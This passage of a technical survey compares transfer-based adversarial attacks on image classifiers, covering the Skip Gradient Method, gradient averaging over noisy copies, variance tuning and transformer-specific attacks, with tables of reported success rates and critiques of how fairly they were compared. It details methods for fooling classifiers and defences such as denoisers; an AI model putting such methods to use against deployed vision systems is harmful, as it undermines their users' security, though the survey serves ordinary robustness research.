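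The 87.65% is higher than the 84.8% that the 2019 paper on translation invariance reported for TI combined with DI. But on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the older result is slightly higher, at 78.0% against 77.75%. Neither difference shows which method is stronger, because the older attack's surrogates included an ordinary Inception v3 and it took ten steps of size 1.6, whereas Wu and colleagues took 20 of size 2.

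With three surrogates, SGM also fell behind DI on at least one normally trained target, Inception v4. SGM reached 82.97% there and DI reached 85.04%, while the two combined reached 89.56%.

### Newer attacks and transformer targets

Wang and colleagues combined SGM with 35 published attacks and used six surrogates: ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, Inception v3, P-DARTS, the vision transformer ViT-B, and Mixer-B, which uses small fully connected networks in place of attention. Three of the ten targets, ConViT-B, TNT-S and Visformer-S, were transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. They used 5,000 images, a bound of 16, ten steps and five runs, similar to the 2020 experiments, but set $\gamma = 0.6$ for every surrogate.

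One row of the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate is suspect. Adding SGM to PGD supposedly raised the success rate on ResNet-152 from 54.54% to 99.98%, with no variation between runs. Attacks normally do that well only on their own surrogate, so the row may come from examples made on ResNet-152 by mistake.

An attack called PI gives a safer estimate of SGM's effect, because PI alone had success rates within half a percentage point of PGD's on all ten targets. Adding SGM raised PI's success rate from 43.41% to 58.33% on DenseNet-201 and from 13.50% to 20.31% on Inception v4. These gains are smaller than the 2020 figures for ResNets, as expected from the weaker decay.

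Strong attacks leave less room for improvement on easy targets. Images made on ResNet-50 with BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, fooled VGG16 97.35% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 98.89%. On ConViT-B, a much harder target, SGM raised BSR's success rate from 14.35% to 26.44%.

Changing the surrogate can raise transfer more than changing the gradient. RFA, an attack that uses a slightly adversarially trained surrogate, fooled ConViT-B 36.82% of the time, compared with 2.78% for PGD on the ordinary ResNet-50. Adding SGM to RFA raised the rate to 51.37%.

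Wang and colleagues also varied the bound from 4 to 16 and found that SGM's relative improvement over PGD held steady.

### Surrogates without skip connections

SGM also works on Inception v3, where the decay favours branches with fewer convolutions. It raised PGD's success rate from 29.74% to 45.43% on VGG16 and from 29.63% to 44.90% on Inception v4. Applying the decay only once instead of at every convolution gave 28.86% and 28.53%, no better than PGD without the decay.

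The gain was even larger for SIA, which applies different random transformations to different blocks of the image. With Inception v3 as the source model, SGM raised SIA's success rate on VGG16 from 44.94% to 80.59%. With P-DARTS as the source model, SGM raised the success rate of another attack, MaskBlock, on VGG19 from 22.64% to 31.94%. SGM can therefore help even without a shortcut around each block, provided the network has paths of different lengths.

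Wang and colleagues used a milder decay of 0.8 when they attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and Inception v3 together. SGM raised PGD's success rate on SENet-154 from 52.28% to 67.95%, but it raised SIA's on Inception v4 only from 90.56% to 90.78%.

The gain they highlight is for MFAA, an attack on the features inside the network, which rose from 61.70% to 90.32% on SENet-154 with SGM. MFAA had reached 67.88% on that target from ResNet-50 alone, so adding two surrogates had made it worse before SGM was applied. Some of the 28.6-point gain may therefore come from fixing a combination that worked badly.

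### Targeted attacks and other defences

Wang and colleagues also ran four targeted attacks from ResNet-50 for 300 steps each. Adding SGM increased the success rate of the Logit attack, which raises the surrogate's raw score for the chosen class, from 37.90% to 63.49% on VGG16 and from 32.12% to 52.76% on Inception v4.

CFM, which mixes features of unaltered images into the surrogate's computation, was already much stronger without SGM. Adding SGM raised its success rate from 81.86% to 84.52% on VGG16 and from 69.50% to 71.09% on Inception v4. The gain was again larger on ConViT-B, where the rate rose from 23.46% to 32.18%.

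SGM did little against more recent adversarially trained networks. When Wang and colleagues added it to five attacks on three such networks, success rates never rose by more than 4.2 percentage points, and no combination exceeded 25.11%. Two of the networks had been trained against changes of at most 4/255, a quarter of the limit for the attacks. The 2020 results on adversarially trained Inception networks are therefore a poor guide to how well SGM works against adversarial training in general.

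A defence that cleans the image with a learned denoiser before classifying it proved more vulnerable. Adding SGM raised PGD's success rate against it from 11.78% to 29.53%. The gain again depended on the attack, and MFAA's success rate rose only from 31.54% to 36.95%.

### Vision transformers as surrogates

Wang and colleagues first repeated the ResNet-18 path experiment on ViT-B. During backpropagation, they skipped the last attention module and the MLP (a small fully connected network) that follows it. This raised the success rate on VGG19 by 2.32 percentage points, about a quarter of the gain in the ResNet-18 experiment. Skipping only the attention module helped more than skipping only the MLP.

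The full method, with decay in every block, gave these results from ViT-B:

| Attack | VGG16 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v4 | ConViT-B | TNT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.34% | 10.04% | 7.61% | 17.07% | 25.99% |
| PGD with SGM | 21.04% | 13.33% | 9.13% | 22.72% | 32.57% |
| SIA | 47.42% | 34.13% | 27.94% | 51.17% | 68.39% |
| SIA with SGM | 56.67% | 44.25% | 34.10% | 61.29% | 78.14% |
| TGR | 25.99% | 17.07% | 11.21% | 26.65% | 39.45% |
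| TGR with SGM | 30.41% | 19.63% | 11.88% | 27.22% | 41.02% |

SGM helped in every case, but it added at most 6.6 points to PGD on any of the ten targets. It added least to TGR (token gradient regularization), an attack designed for transformers, on the transformer targets. A transformer represents each patch of the image by a vector called a token, and TGR alters gradients inside the blocks by setting the largest token gradients to zero. SGM added less than one point to TGR on ConViT-B.

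The attention and MLP modules respond differently to gradient decay. Wang and colleagues gave each module its own decay factor and tried values from 0.1 to 1. Decaying only the MLP gradient did not improve transfer. Decaying the attention gradient too much made the attack worse than using no decay. Moderate decay in both modules worked best. The best factor for the MLP hardly depended on the factor for attention, so an attacker can tune the two factors separately.

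Mixer-B also benefited from the Skip Gradient Method (SGM). With DI as the base attack, SGM added 10.42 points on ConViT-B and 7.30 on VGG16. Wang and colleagues report that a version of the method also improves transfer between language models.

Ming, Ren and colleagues obtained less favourable results on transformers in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (2024). They made adversarial examples from 1,000 images on four surrogates, with SGM as one of the baselines. Every attack included momentum. The averages below cover seven transformer targets and seven convolutional targets, three of them adversarially trained.

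| Surrogate | Transformer targets, momentum only | Transformer targets, with SGM | Convolutional targets, momentum only | Convolutional targets, with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9% | 58.9% | 24.9% | 23.5% |
| PiT-B | 36.7% | 61.6% | 25.6% | 34.2% |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1% | 81.5% | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| Visformer-S | 42.5% | 37.3% | 32.1% | 26.7% |

SGM reduced transfer from Visformer-S to both transformer and convolutional targets. From ViT-B/16, it improved transfer to transformers but slightly reduced it to every convolutional target, whereas Wang and colleagues had found gains on both kinds of target with PGD.

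The strength of the decay may explain part of this disagreement. Ming and colleagues kept the original settings of each baseline, and the 2020 paper gives values of $\gamma$ only for ResNets and DenseNets. Its values for multi-step attacks are all below the 0.6 that Wang and colleagues used on transformers. Visformer-S is also an unusual transformer because it is shallow and uses convolutions in place of some standard components.

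### Attacks that reweight gradients inside transformer blocks

Whereas SGM weakens every module by the same factor, later transformer attacks choose which tokens, modules or blocks to weaken. Ming and colleagues call their version adaptive token tuning (ATT). Instead of setting the largest token gradients to zero as TGR does, ATT multiplies them by

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\Phi_l}{\Phi_{l+1}}}\right),$$

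where $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the token gradients in block $l$ and $\Phi_{l+1}$ the variance in the next block. Here $\gamma$ scales selected tokens, not a whole residual module as in SGM.

Ming and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The factor is 0.5 if the variances in one block and the next are equal. If the first variance is four times the second, the square root of their ratio is 2 and the factor is $0.5 + 0.01(1-2) = 0.49$. At these settings, the rule roughly halves the largest token gradients, and the adaptive part changes little unless the variances differ enormously.

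ATT also removes the attention gradient in the later blocks and shrinks the gradients of the other parts by factors tuned for each surrogate. It keeps the gradients of the queries, keys and values, the three quantities from which attention computes its output. Some gradient can therefore still pass through the module, whereas setting SGM's factor to zero would cut off the module entirely. For this reason, ATT does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that too little attention gradient harms transfer.

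Without dropping any image patches, ATT averaged 77.4% against transformer targets from ViT-B/16 and 67.0% from Visformer-S, compared with 58.9% and 37.3% for SGM. Against convolutional targets, ATT averaged 43.9% and 61.7% from the same two surrogates. The comparison favours ATT somewhat, since its authors tuned it for each surrogate but left the baselines at their original settings. On Visformer-S, ATT worked best without removing attention gradients.

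*TESSER* (2025) builds on ATT. It sets the attention gradient to zero in all blocks from a chosen depth onwards, and in every block it multiplies the attention, query-key-value and MLP gradients by separate factors between 0 and 1:

$$g_l^{(m)} \leftarrow \omega^{(m)} g_l^{(m)}.$$

Here $m$ is the part of the block and $l$ is the block's position. The factor $\omega^{(m)}$ works much like SGM's $\gamma$, except that each part has its own value. TESSER then amplifies the gradients assumed to carry information about the image's content.

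*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) changes the surrogate's forward pass. It varies the attention maps, which set how much each token draws on the others, and applies momentum to the token embeddings. This changes the surrogate's scores and loss as well as the resulting gradient, whereas SGM changes only the gradient.

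## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image

SGM changes how the gradient flows back through the surrogate, but it still computes that gradient at a single image. The variance-reduced attack leaves backpropagation alone. It computes ordinary gradients at many noisy copies of the image and averages them. Lei Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2018, in the same paper that compared single-step and multi-step attacks. (Lei Wu is not the Wu who led the work on SGM.)

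At each step, the attacker makes $m$ copies of the current image $x^*_t$ and adds random noise $\xi_i$ to each. The noise shifts every pixel value separately, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker then averages the $m$ gradients and steps along the sign of the average:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x^*_t + \xi_i, y), \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(G_t)\big\}.$$

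The attacker uses the noise only to compute the gradient and leaves it out of the finished adversarial example. Wu and colleagues call the iterative version vr-IGSM and the single-step version vr-FGSM. They usually set $\sigma = 15$ and $m = 20$, so a five-step attack needs 100 gradient evaluations.

Noise of this width is large compared with the perturbation bound, which is 15 in most of the paper's ImageNet experiments. It moves about a third of the pixel values in each copy by more than 15. The noisy copies therefore lie outside the region that the adversarial example may occupy, and the averaged gradient reflects this wider neighbourhood.

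### The gradient of a smoothed loss

Define the smoothed loss at an image as the average loss over all its possible noisy versions:

$$J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[J(x+\xi, y)\big].$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla_x J_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x J(x+\xi, y)\big].$$

$G_t$ estimates the gradient of $J_\sigma$ from $m$ noise patterns, because averaging over every possible pattern is impossible. Apart from sampling error, the variance-reduced attack is therefore I-FGSM applied to $J_\sigma$ instead of the original loss. SGM's direction, by contrast, may not be the gradient of any function.

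The surrogate tends to misclassify an image with a high smoothed loss even with added noise. Wu and colleagues expected that an adversarial example that still fooled the surrogate under random noise would also fool a different model.

Smoothing flattens features of the loss that are narrow compared with the noise. If the loss contains a wave that repeats every $P$ units as one pixel value changes, averaging multiplies the wave's height by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$. At $\sigma = 15$, a wave with a period of 20 almost disappears, while one with a period of 200 keeps 89% of its height. At $\sigma = 60$, the longer wave would keep 17%.

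### A one-pixel example

Let $u$ be the distance of one pixel from its current value, and suppose that the surrogate's loss has the slope

$$0.5 - \cos(2\pi u/20).$$

Suppose the surrogate's loss rises by 0.5 on average for each unit increase in a pixel's value $u$, with a ripple that repeats every 20 units. Suppose the target's loss has the same trend but no ripple, so its slope is 0.5 everywhere. At the current value, $u = 0$, the surrogate's slope is $-0.5$, so I-FGSM would lower the pixel, which lowers the target's loss.

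Now take four noisy copies:

| Noise added to the pixel | Slope of the surrogate's loss there |
|---|---|
| +2 | −0.31 |
| −6 | 0.81 |
| +14 | 0.81 |
| −25 | 0.50 |
| Average of the four slopes | 0.45 |

The gradient from the first copy has the wrong sign, but the average has the right sign and is close to the smoothed slope of 0.50. With noise this wide, the gradient from a single random copy would have the wrong sign about one time in three.

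### Sampling error and smoothing bias

Two kinds of error can make the averaged gradient differ from the surrogate's gradient at the image. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) separates the same two errors for methods that estimate gradients from function values alone.

The averaged gradient has sampling error because $m$ is finite. If one entry of the gradient varies between noisy copies with standard deviation $s$, its average over $m$ independent copies has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{m}$. Averaging 20 copies therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 4.5. Halving the remaining error requires 80 copies, which takes four times as much computation.

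The attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so sampling error matters most for entries close to zero. If an entry is normally distributed across noisy copies with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, a single gradient gives it the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 20 gradients reduces this to 19%, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2%.

The second error is the bias from smoothing, which remains however many copies the attacker uses. For a single pixel and a smooth loss, expanding the derivative around $x$ gives

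$$\mathbb{E}\big[J'(x+\xi)\big] = J'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 J'''(x) + \dots$$

The term linear in $\xi$ averages to zero, so for small noise the bias grows with the square of $\sigma$. *Stochastic Variational Optimization* (2018) derives the same rate for an estimator based on function values.

*ZOAF* (2026), a paper on circuit design, gives a bound on the bias that also holds for wide noise. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points, the bias is at most $L\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. Most image classifiers have no finite $L$ because their gradients jump wherever a ReLU switches on or off, so the bound gives no usable number for them.

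The ordinary gradient has no sampling error, because it involves no random sampling, and no bias, because it is exactly the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A transfer attacker accepts some sampling error in exchange for the bias, which removes small-scale fluctuations in the surrogate's loss. The name "variance-reduced" is therefore a little misleading. The published version, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020), renamed the method the smoothed gradient attack.

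### Agreement with the target's gradient

Wu and colleagues tested whether averaging gives a more transferable direction by measuring the cosine similarity between the surrogate's averaged gradient and the target's ordinary gradient. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They used 5,000 ImageNet images, $\sigma = 15$ and two pairs of models. One pair was within the VGG family, and the other had DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a VGG network as the target.

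For both pairs, the averaged gradient was more similar to the target's gradient than the ordinary one was, and the similarity rose steadily with $m$. But no average similarity in Wu and Zhu's plot exceeds about 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. That is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.003.

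Wu and colleagues also split a ResNet-34 gradient into the part along the averaged gradient, estimated from 1,000 noisy copies, and the remainder perpendicular to it. For the image they examined, a small change along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged gradient also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not. They take this as evidence that attacks transfer poorly because a surrogate's gradient fluctuates too much from point to point.

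### Choosing the noise width and the number of copies

Wu and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ on the single-step attack. Success rose and then fell as the noise widened, as the two effects above would predict, because narrow noise leaves the ripples in place and very wide noise also flattens the trend. The best value was about 15 for ResNet-18 and about 20 for DenseNet-161.

Wu and Zhu instead give a single optimal $\sigma$ of about 15. They tested ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161 as surrogates against ResNet-152 and VGG11, with 30 noisy copies and a perturbation bound of 10. They used the same number of gradient evaluations for every value of $\sigma$, so only the noise width can account for the differences in results.

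Using more copies raised success at every perturbation bound, but the gains began to level off at about 30. This fits the square-root rule, by which the sampling error falls to 32% of a single copy's with 10 copies, 18% with 30 and 14% with 50. Most of the other experiments used 20 copies.

### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Wu and colleagues attacked three networks trained on it: LeNet, an early and simple design (76.9% test accuracy), ResNet-20 (92.4%) and a DenseNet (94.2%). They bounded the perturbation at 10.

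FGSM used one gradient evaluation and five-step I-FGSM used five, while the two averaged attacks used 100 each. One of them took a single step with 100 noisy copies, and the other took five steps with 20 copies per step.

| Surrogate and target | FGSM (1 evaluation) | vr-FGSM (100) | I-FGSM (5) | vr-IGSM (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 to DenseNet | 71.6% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 97.6% |
| DenseNet to ResNet-20 | 72.0% | 90.5% | 92.9% | 99.0% |
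| ResNet-20 to LeNet | 25.4% | 30.3% | 24.9% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet to LeNet | 26.0% | 31.9% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| LeNet to ResNet-20 | 29.0% | 28.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| LeNet to DenseNet | 28.7% | 29.0% | 30.6% | 31.3% |

Averaging greatly improved transfer between the two accurate networks but barely improved transfer from LeNet. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet has learned the data so poorly that its class boundaries differ from those of the other two. In terms of the one-pixel example, smoothing removes the ripples from LeNet's loss, but the underlying trend does not match the target's.

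The success rates against LeNet may be inflated. LeNet misclassifies 23.1% of unaltered test images, and Wu and colleagues describe removing misclassified images only for ImageNet. If they kept such images for CIFAR-10, most of the successes against LeNet were images it already misclassified without the attack.

Both averaged attacks used 100 evaluations, so the table also compares two ways of dividing them. Five steps with 20 copies each did better than one step with 100 copies in transfers between the accurate networks, by 7.6 and 8.5 points. Against LeNet, the single step did better by about three points.

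### Single-step attacks and momentum on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared a single-step attack that used one gradient with a version that averaged 20 gradients. Averaging raised the success rate by 16 to 32 percentage points across 20 pairs of ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks. For attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152, the rate rose from 34.4% to 66.7%. Averaging also did better on every pair when both attacks were multi-step and used 100 gradient evaluations each.

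In their comparison with momentum, all three attacks took five steps, but MI-FGSM used five gradient evaluations and the two averaged attacks used 100 each.

| Surrogate and target | MI-FGSM (5 evaluations) | vr-IGSM (100) | vr-IGSM with momentum (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121 | 65.6% | 73.1% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-18 to VGG13 | 70.4% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18 | 72.7% | 84.5% | 91.1% |
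| DenseNet-121 to VGG13 | 68.7% | 80.3% | 86.7% |
| VGG13 to ResNet-18 | 43.1% | 58.6% | 74.3% |
| VGG13 to DenseNet-121 | 28.4% | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Averaging beat momentum by 7 to 16 points but took 20 times the computation, so the table can't show which works better with equal computation. The last two columns compare the averaged attack with and without momentum, which added 6 to 16 points without extra computation. Both methods average gradients, but they evidently have different effects. Momentum accumulates gradients from points the attack has already visited, while the other method averages gradients from noisy copies around the current point.

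### Targeted attacks on ensembles

The targeted experiments used several surrogates at once and ran for 20 steps with a perturbation bound of 20. For each surrogate, the plain attack needed 20 gradient evaluations and the averaged attack needed 400.

| Surrogates | Target | I-FGSM (20 evaluations per surrogate) | vr-IGSM (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 11.6% | 37.1% |
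| ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | 2.6% | 14.1% |
| The same two with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | 30.3% | 55.2% |
| The same two with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG16 | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| VGG11, VGG13, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | 10.1% | 35.1% |
| VGG11, VGG13, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | 42.1% | 72.1% |

These gains are large, and averaging with two surrogates did better than the plain attack with four. But averaging used 800 evaluations in total, compared with 80 for the plain attack, so adding surrogates improved the attack with much less computation.

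Some of the gap might close if the plain attack took more steps. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Wu and colleagues found that the best step size for targeted attacks was about 15, which is very large for a bound of 20. More iterations improved transfer at that step size but reduced it at a step size of 5. They attribute the reduction to overfitting.

They also ran untargeted attacks on ensembles, again with unequal budgets of 100 and 1,000 evaluations per surrogate. The plain attack already did well on similar targets, so averaging helped most on the harder ones. With ResNet-34, VGG16 and AlexNet as surrogates, averaging raised the success rate against ResNet-152 from 54.6% to 87.2%.

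### Survival under blur, noise, rotation and compression

An image may change before it reaches the target, for example through compression or photography. Wu and colleagues made adversarial examples on DenseNet-121 with a bound of 15, transformed them and tested them on ResNet-34. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classifies correctly after the transformation.

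The tests covered rotations of up to 30 degrees, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 25, Gaussian blur with a radius of up to 2, and JPEG compression down to a quality of 60. Examples made with averaged gradients had lower destruction rates than those made with ordinary gradients under all four transformations. Judging from the published plots, the most fragile attack lost roughly a quarter of its successes under the strongest rotation, 30% under JPEG compression, half under noise and 60% under blur.

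The attack optimises only for robustness to Gaussian noise, but it is also robust to the other three transformations. Wu and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from one transformation to another. A simpler possible explanation is that averaging pushes the image further into the wrong class, which would make any small change less likely to bring it back. The computing budgets were again unequal because each averaged attack used 20 copies, and therefore 20 times as many gradient evaluations as its plain counterpart.

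### Changes in the published version

The success rates that appear in both versions of the paper are identical. Wu and Zhu reprint the momentum figures and most of the targeted ones, but leave out VGG13 as a target. They also drop the CIFAR-10 attack results and the untargeted ensemble results, although they still cite CIFAR-10 experiments in the abstract as confirmation that the method works. The 97.6% success rate from ResNet-20 to DenseNet therefore appears only in the 2018 version.

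### Tests by other groups

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) directly compared gradient averaging with momentum and SGM in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. Each attack took 100 steps under a perturbation bound of 16. For every attack, they used other target models to choose the best of the 100 intermediate images, so overfitting in later steps could not lower a method's result.

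| Surrogate | Attack | VGG16 | SENet-154 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | MI | 69.7% | 52.7% | 46.1% | 40.0% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Averaging | 83.1% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-152 | SGM | 87.7% | 74.3% | 64.0% | 60.5% | 57.1% |
| DenseNet-201 | MI | 76.4% | 65.4% | 53.7% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | Averaging | 88.5% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 71.8% |
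| DenseNet-201 | SGM | 87.1% | 83.0% | 72.0% | 71.9% | 68.2% |

In the full comparison, which also included ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates, averaging beat momentum on all 26 pairs and SGM on 15 of them. SGM always did better on SENet-154, while averaging did better on the three Inception networks from every surrogate except ResNet-34.

For the same number of steps, momentum and SGM each needed 100 gradient evaluations, while averaging needed 100 for each noisy copy, or 2,000 with the usual 20 copies. SGM performed nearly as well as averaging, or better, with a small fraction of the gradient evaluations.

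The same experiments suggest that the methods complement each other. Wang, Ren and colleagues combined SGM with a penalty of their own, then added momentum and averaging. This addition raised the success rate on all 26 pairs. For attacks from ResNet-152 on Inception v3, for instance, it rose from 69.2% to 79.1%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from averaging, because they added it together with momentum.

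*Curls & Whey* (Shi, Wang and Han, 2019) reports a less favourable test. It measured the smallest change to the image that fooled the target, so lower is better, and its attacks stepped along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The procedure also checked the target's answers during the attack, which a strict transfer attack is not allowed to do. All the iterative attacks made the same number of these checks, but the averaged attack needed extra gradient evaluations for its noisy copies.

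Compared with I-FGSM, averaging lowered the median change on 21 of 24 pairs of normally trained models, but usually only slightly. From Inception v3 to NASNet, for example, the median fell from 1.377 to 1.357. The gains may be small because the noise was weak. Shi and colleagues set the noise width to 1, but their own attack, which also adds noise, worked best on one model pair at a width of about 10.

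Averaging did worse than I-FGSM against two adversarially trained networks. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, it raised the median change needed to fool the network from 2.88 to 3.28 on Inception v3 and from 3.32 to 3.38 on Inception-ResNet v2.

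## Variance tuning: correcting each step with the previous neighbourhood

Variance tuning adds a correction to the surrogate's gradient at the current image, computed from noisy copies of the previous image. The variance-reduced attack instead replaces the gradient with an average over noisy copies of the current image. Wang and He (2021) introduced variance tuning in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* and added it to two momentum attacks, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, to produce VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM.

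### One step of VMI-FGSM

The momentum $g_0$ and the correction $v_0$ both start at zero. Each step then does the following:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, $\hat g_{t+1} = \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y)$.
2. Add the correction left over from the previous step, which gives $c_t = \hat g_{t+1} + v_t$. Divide $c_t$ by its total absolute value and add the result to the momentum:
$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + c_t / \|c_t\|_1.$$
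3. Make $N$ neighbours of the current image by adding noise $r_i$ to it. Each pixel's noise is equally likely to take any value between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $\beta\epsilon$. The neighbours' gradients give the correction for the next step:
$$v_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x^*_t + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x^*_t, y).$$
4. Move the image: $x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$.

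The first step of VMI-FGSM is the same as in MI-FGSM, because $v_0 = 0$. VNI-FGSM differs from VMI-FGSM only in computing $\hat g_{t+1}$ slightly ahead, at $x^*_t + \alpha\mu g_t$.

Wang and He set $N = 20$ and $\beta = 1.5$, so at a bound of 16 the noise can change a pixel by up to 24 in either direction. Its standard deviation is 13.9, close to the 15 that Wu and Zhu recommend for Gaussian averaging, which also usually used 20 copies.

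Take the same two pixels with values 100 and 150, a step size of 1.6 and $\mu = 1$. The surrogate's gradient is $(0.8, -0.2)$ at the original image and $(0.9, 0.1)$ after one step. With $N = 2$, suppose the two neighbours of the original image have gradients $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the correction for the second step is $(0.5, 0.5) - (0.8, -0.2) = (-0.3, 0.7)$.

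| Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image before the step | (100, 150) | (101.6, 148.4) |
| Gradient there | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Correction from the previous step | (0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.7) |
| Gradient plus correction | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| The same, divided by its total absolute value | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.43, 0.57) |
| Momentum | (0.8, −0.2) | (1.23, 0.37) |
| Image after the step | (101.6, 148.4) | (103.2, 150.0) |

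MI-FGSM would lower the second pixel again, to 146.8. VMI-FGSM raises it because the gradients around the original image were positive for that pixel, even though the gradient at the image itself was negative.

### What the correction measures

Wang and He call the correction the "gradient variance", but it is the difference between the neighbours' mean gradient and the gradient at the image. Unlike a statistical variance, which is an average squared deviation, it can be negative and doesn't measure how widely the gradients scatter. If one gradient entry is 0 at the image and $-5$ and $5$ at two neighbours, the neighbours' variance is 25 and the correction is 0. Apart from sampling error, the correction equals the smoothing bias of the averaged gradient, measured at the previous step.

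Writing $\bar G(x)$ for the average gradient around $x$, the quantity that enters the momentum is

$$\hat g_{t+1} + v_t = \bar G(x^*_{t-1}) + \big[\nabla_x J(x^*_t, y) - \nabla_x J(x^*_{t-1}, y)\big].$$

The attack takes the average gradient from the previous neighbourhood and adds the change in the gradient since then. This update has the same form as stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), one of the training methods that Wang and He cite as inspiration. SVRG corrects the gradient on one training example with a stored average over all of them to make training converge faster. Wang and He instead average gradients over neighbours of an image to improve transfer.

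If the correction came from the current image, the two single gradients would cancel and leave $\bar G(x^*_t)$, which is plain averaging with uniform noise. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also devised variance tuning, presents the method this way, but the 2021 algorithm uses the correction from the previous step.

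Reusing the previous step's correction works well when the gradient's local irregularities barely change between steps. Suppose one pixel's loss has a slope of $0.5 - \cos(2\pi u/3.2)$, a steady rise with a ripple that repeats every 3.2 units. At $u = 1.6$ the slope is 1.5 and the neighbourhood average is 0.5, so the correction is $-1$. The pixel then moves to 3.2, where the slope is $-0.5$. Adding the old correction gives $-1.5$, but averaging around the new point would give 0.5, the true trend. A ripple much longer than the step would not cause this error.

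The delay doesn't save computation either, since VMI-FGSM samples 20 new neighbours at every step. Averaging around the current point did better in a later experiment by Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), who attacked eight unseen models from ResNet-50 in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. Plain averaging with momentum had an average success rate of 63.7%, compared with 48.1% for VMI-FGSM in the same paper. Some of that gap may come from the noise range, since Niu and colleagues' own method samples up to 2 times the bound and standard VMI-FGSM samples up to 1.5 times.

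### Results from single surrogates

Wang and He used 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, nearly all of which the tested models classified correctly. Every attack took ten steps of size 1.6 under a bound of 16, with $\mu = 1$. The surrogates were Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101, and the targets also included the three standard adversarially trained networks.

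| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 43.6% | 71.7% | 51.7% | 76.5% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-101 | 35.7% | 60.2% | 41.3% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3 (ens3) | 13.1% | 32.8% | 13.5% | 35.0% |
| Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 6.2% | 17.5% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-101 | Inception v3 | 58.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% | 79.8% |
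| ResNet-101 | Inception v4 | 51.6% | 68.9% | 58.3% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Inception v3 (ens3) | 23.9% | 45.2% | 24.5% | 46.1% |

VMI-FGSM beat MI-FGSM on all 24 pairs of a surrogate and an unseen target, by 11 to 28 points. But it used about 20 times as many gradient evaluations, so these gains don't show how much the correction would help with an equal number of evaluations. Success on the surrogates hardly changed.

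Looking ahead helped on normally trained targets, where VNI-FGSM beat VMI-FGSM by 2 to 7 points. On adversarially trained targets, they differed by at most 2.2 points.

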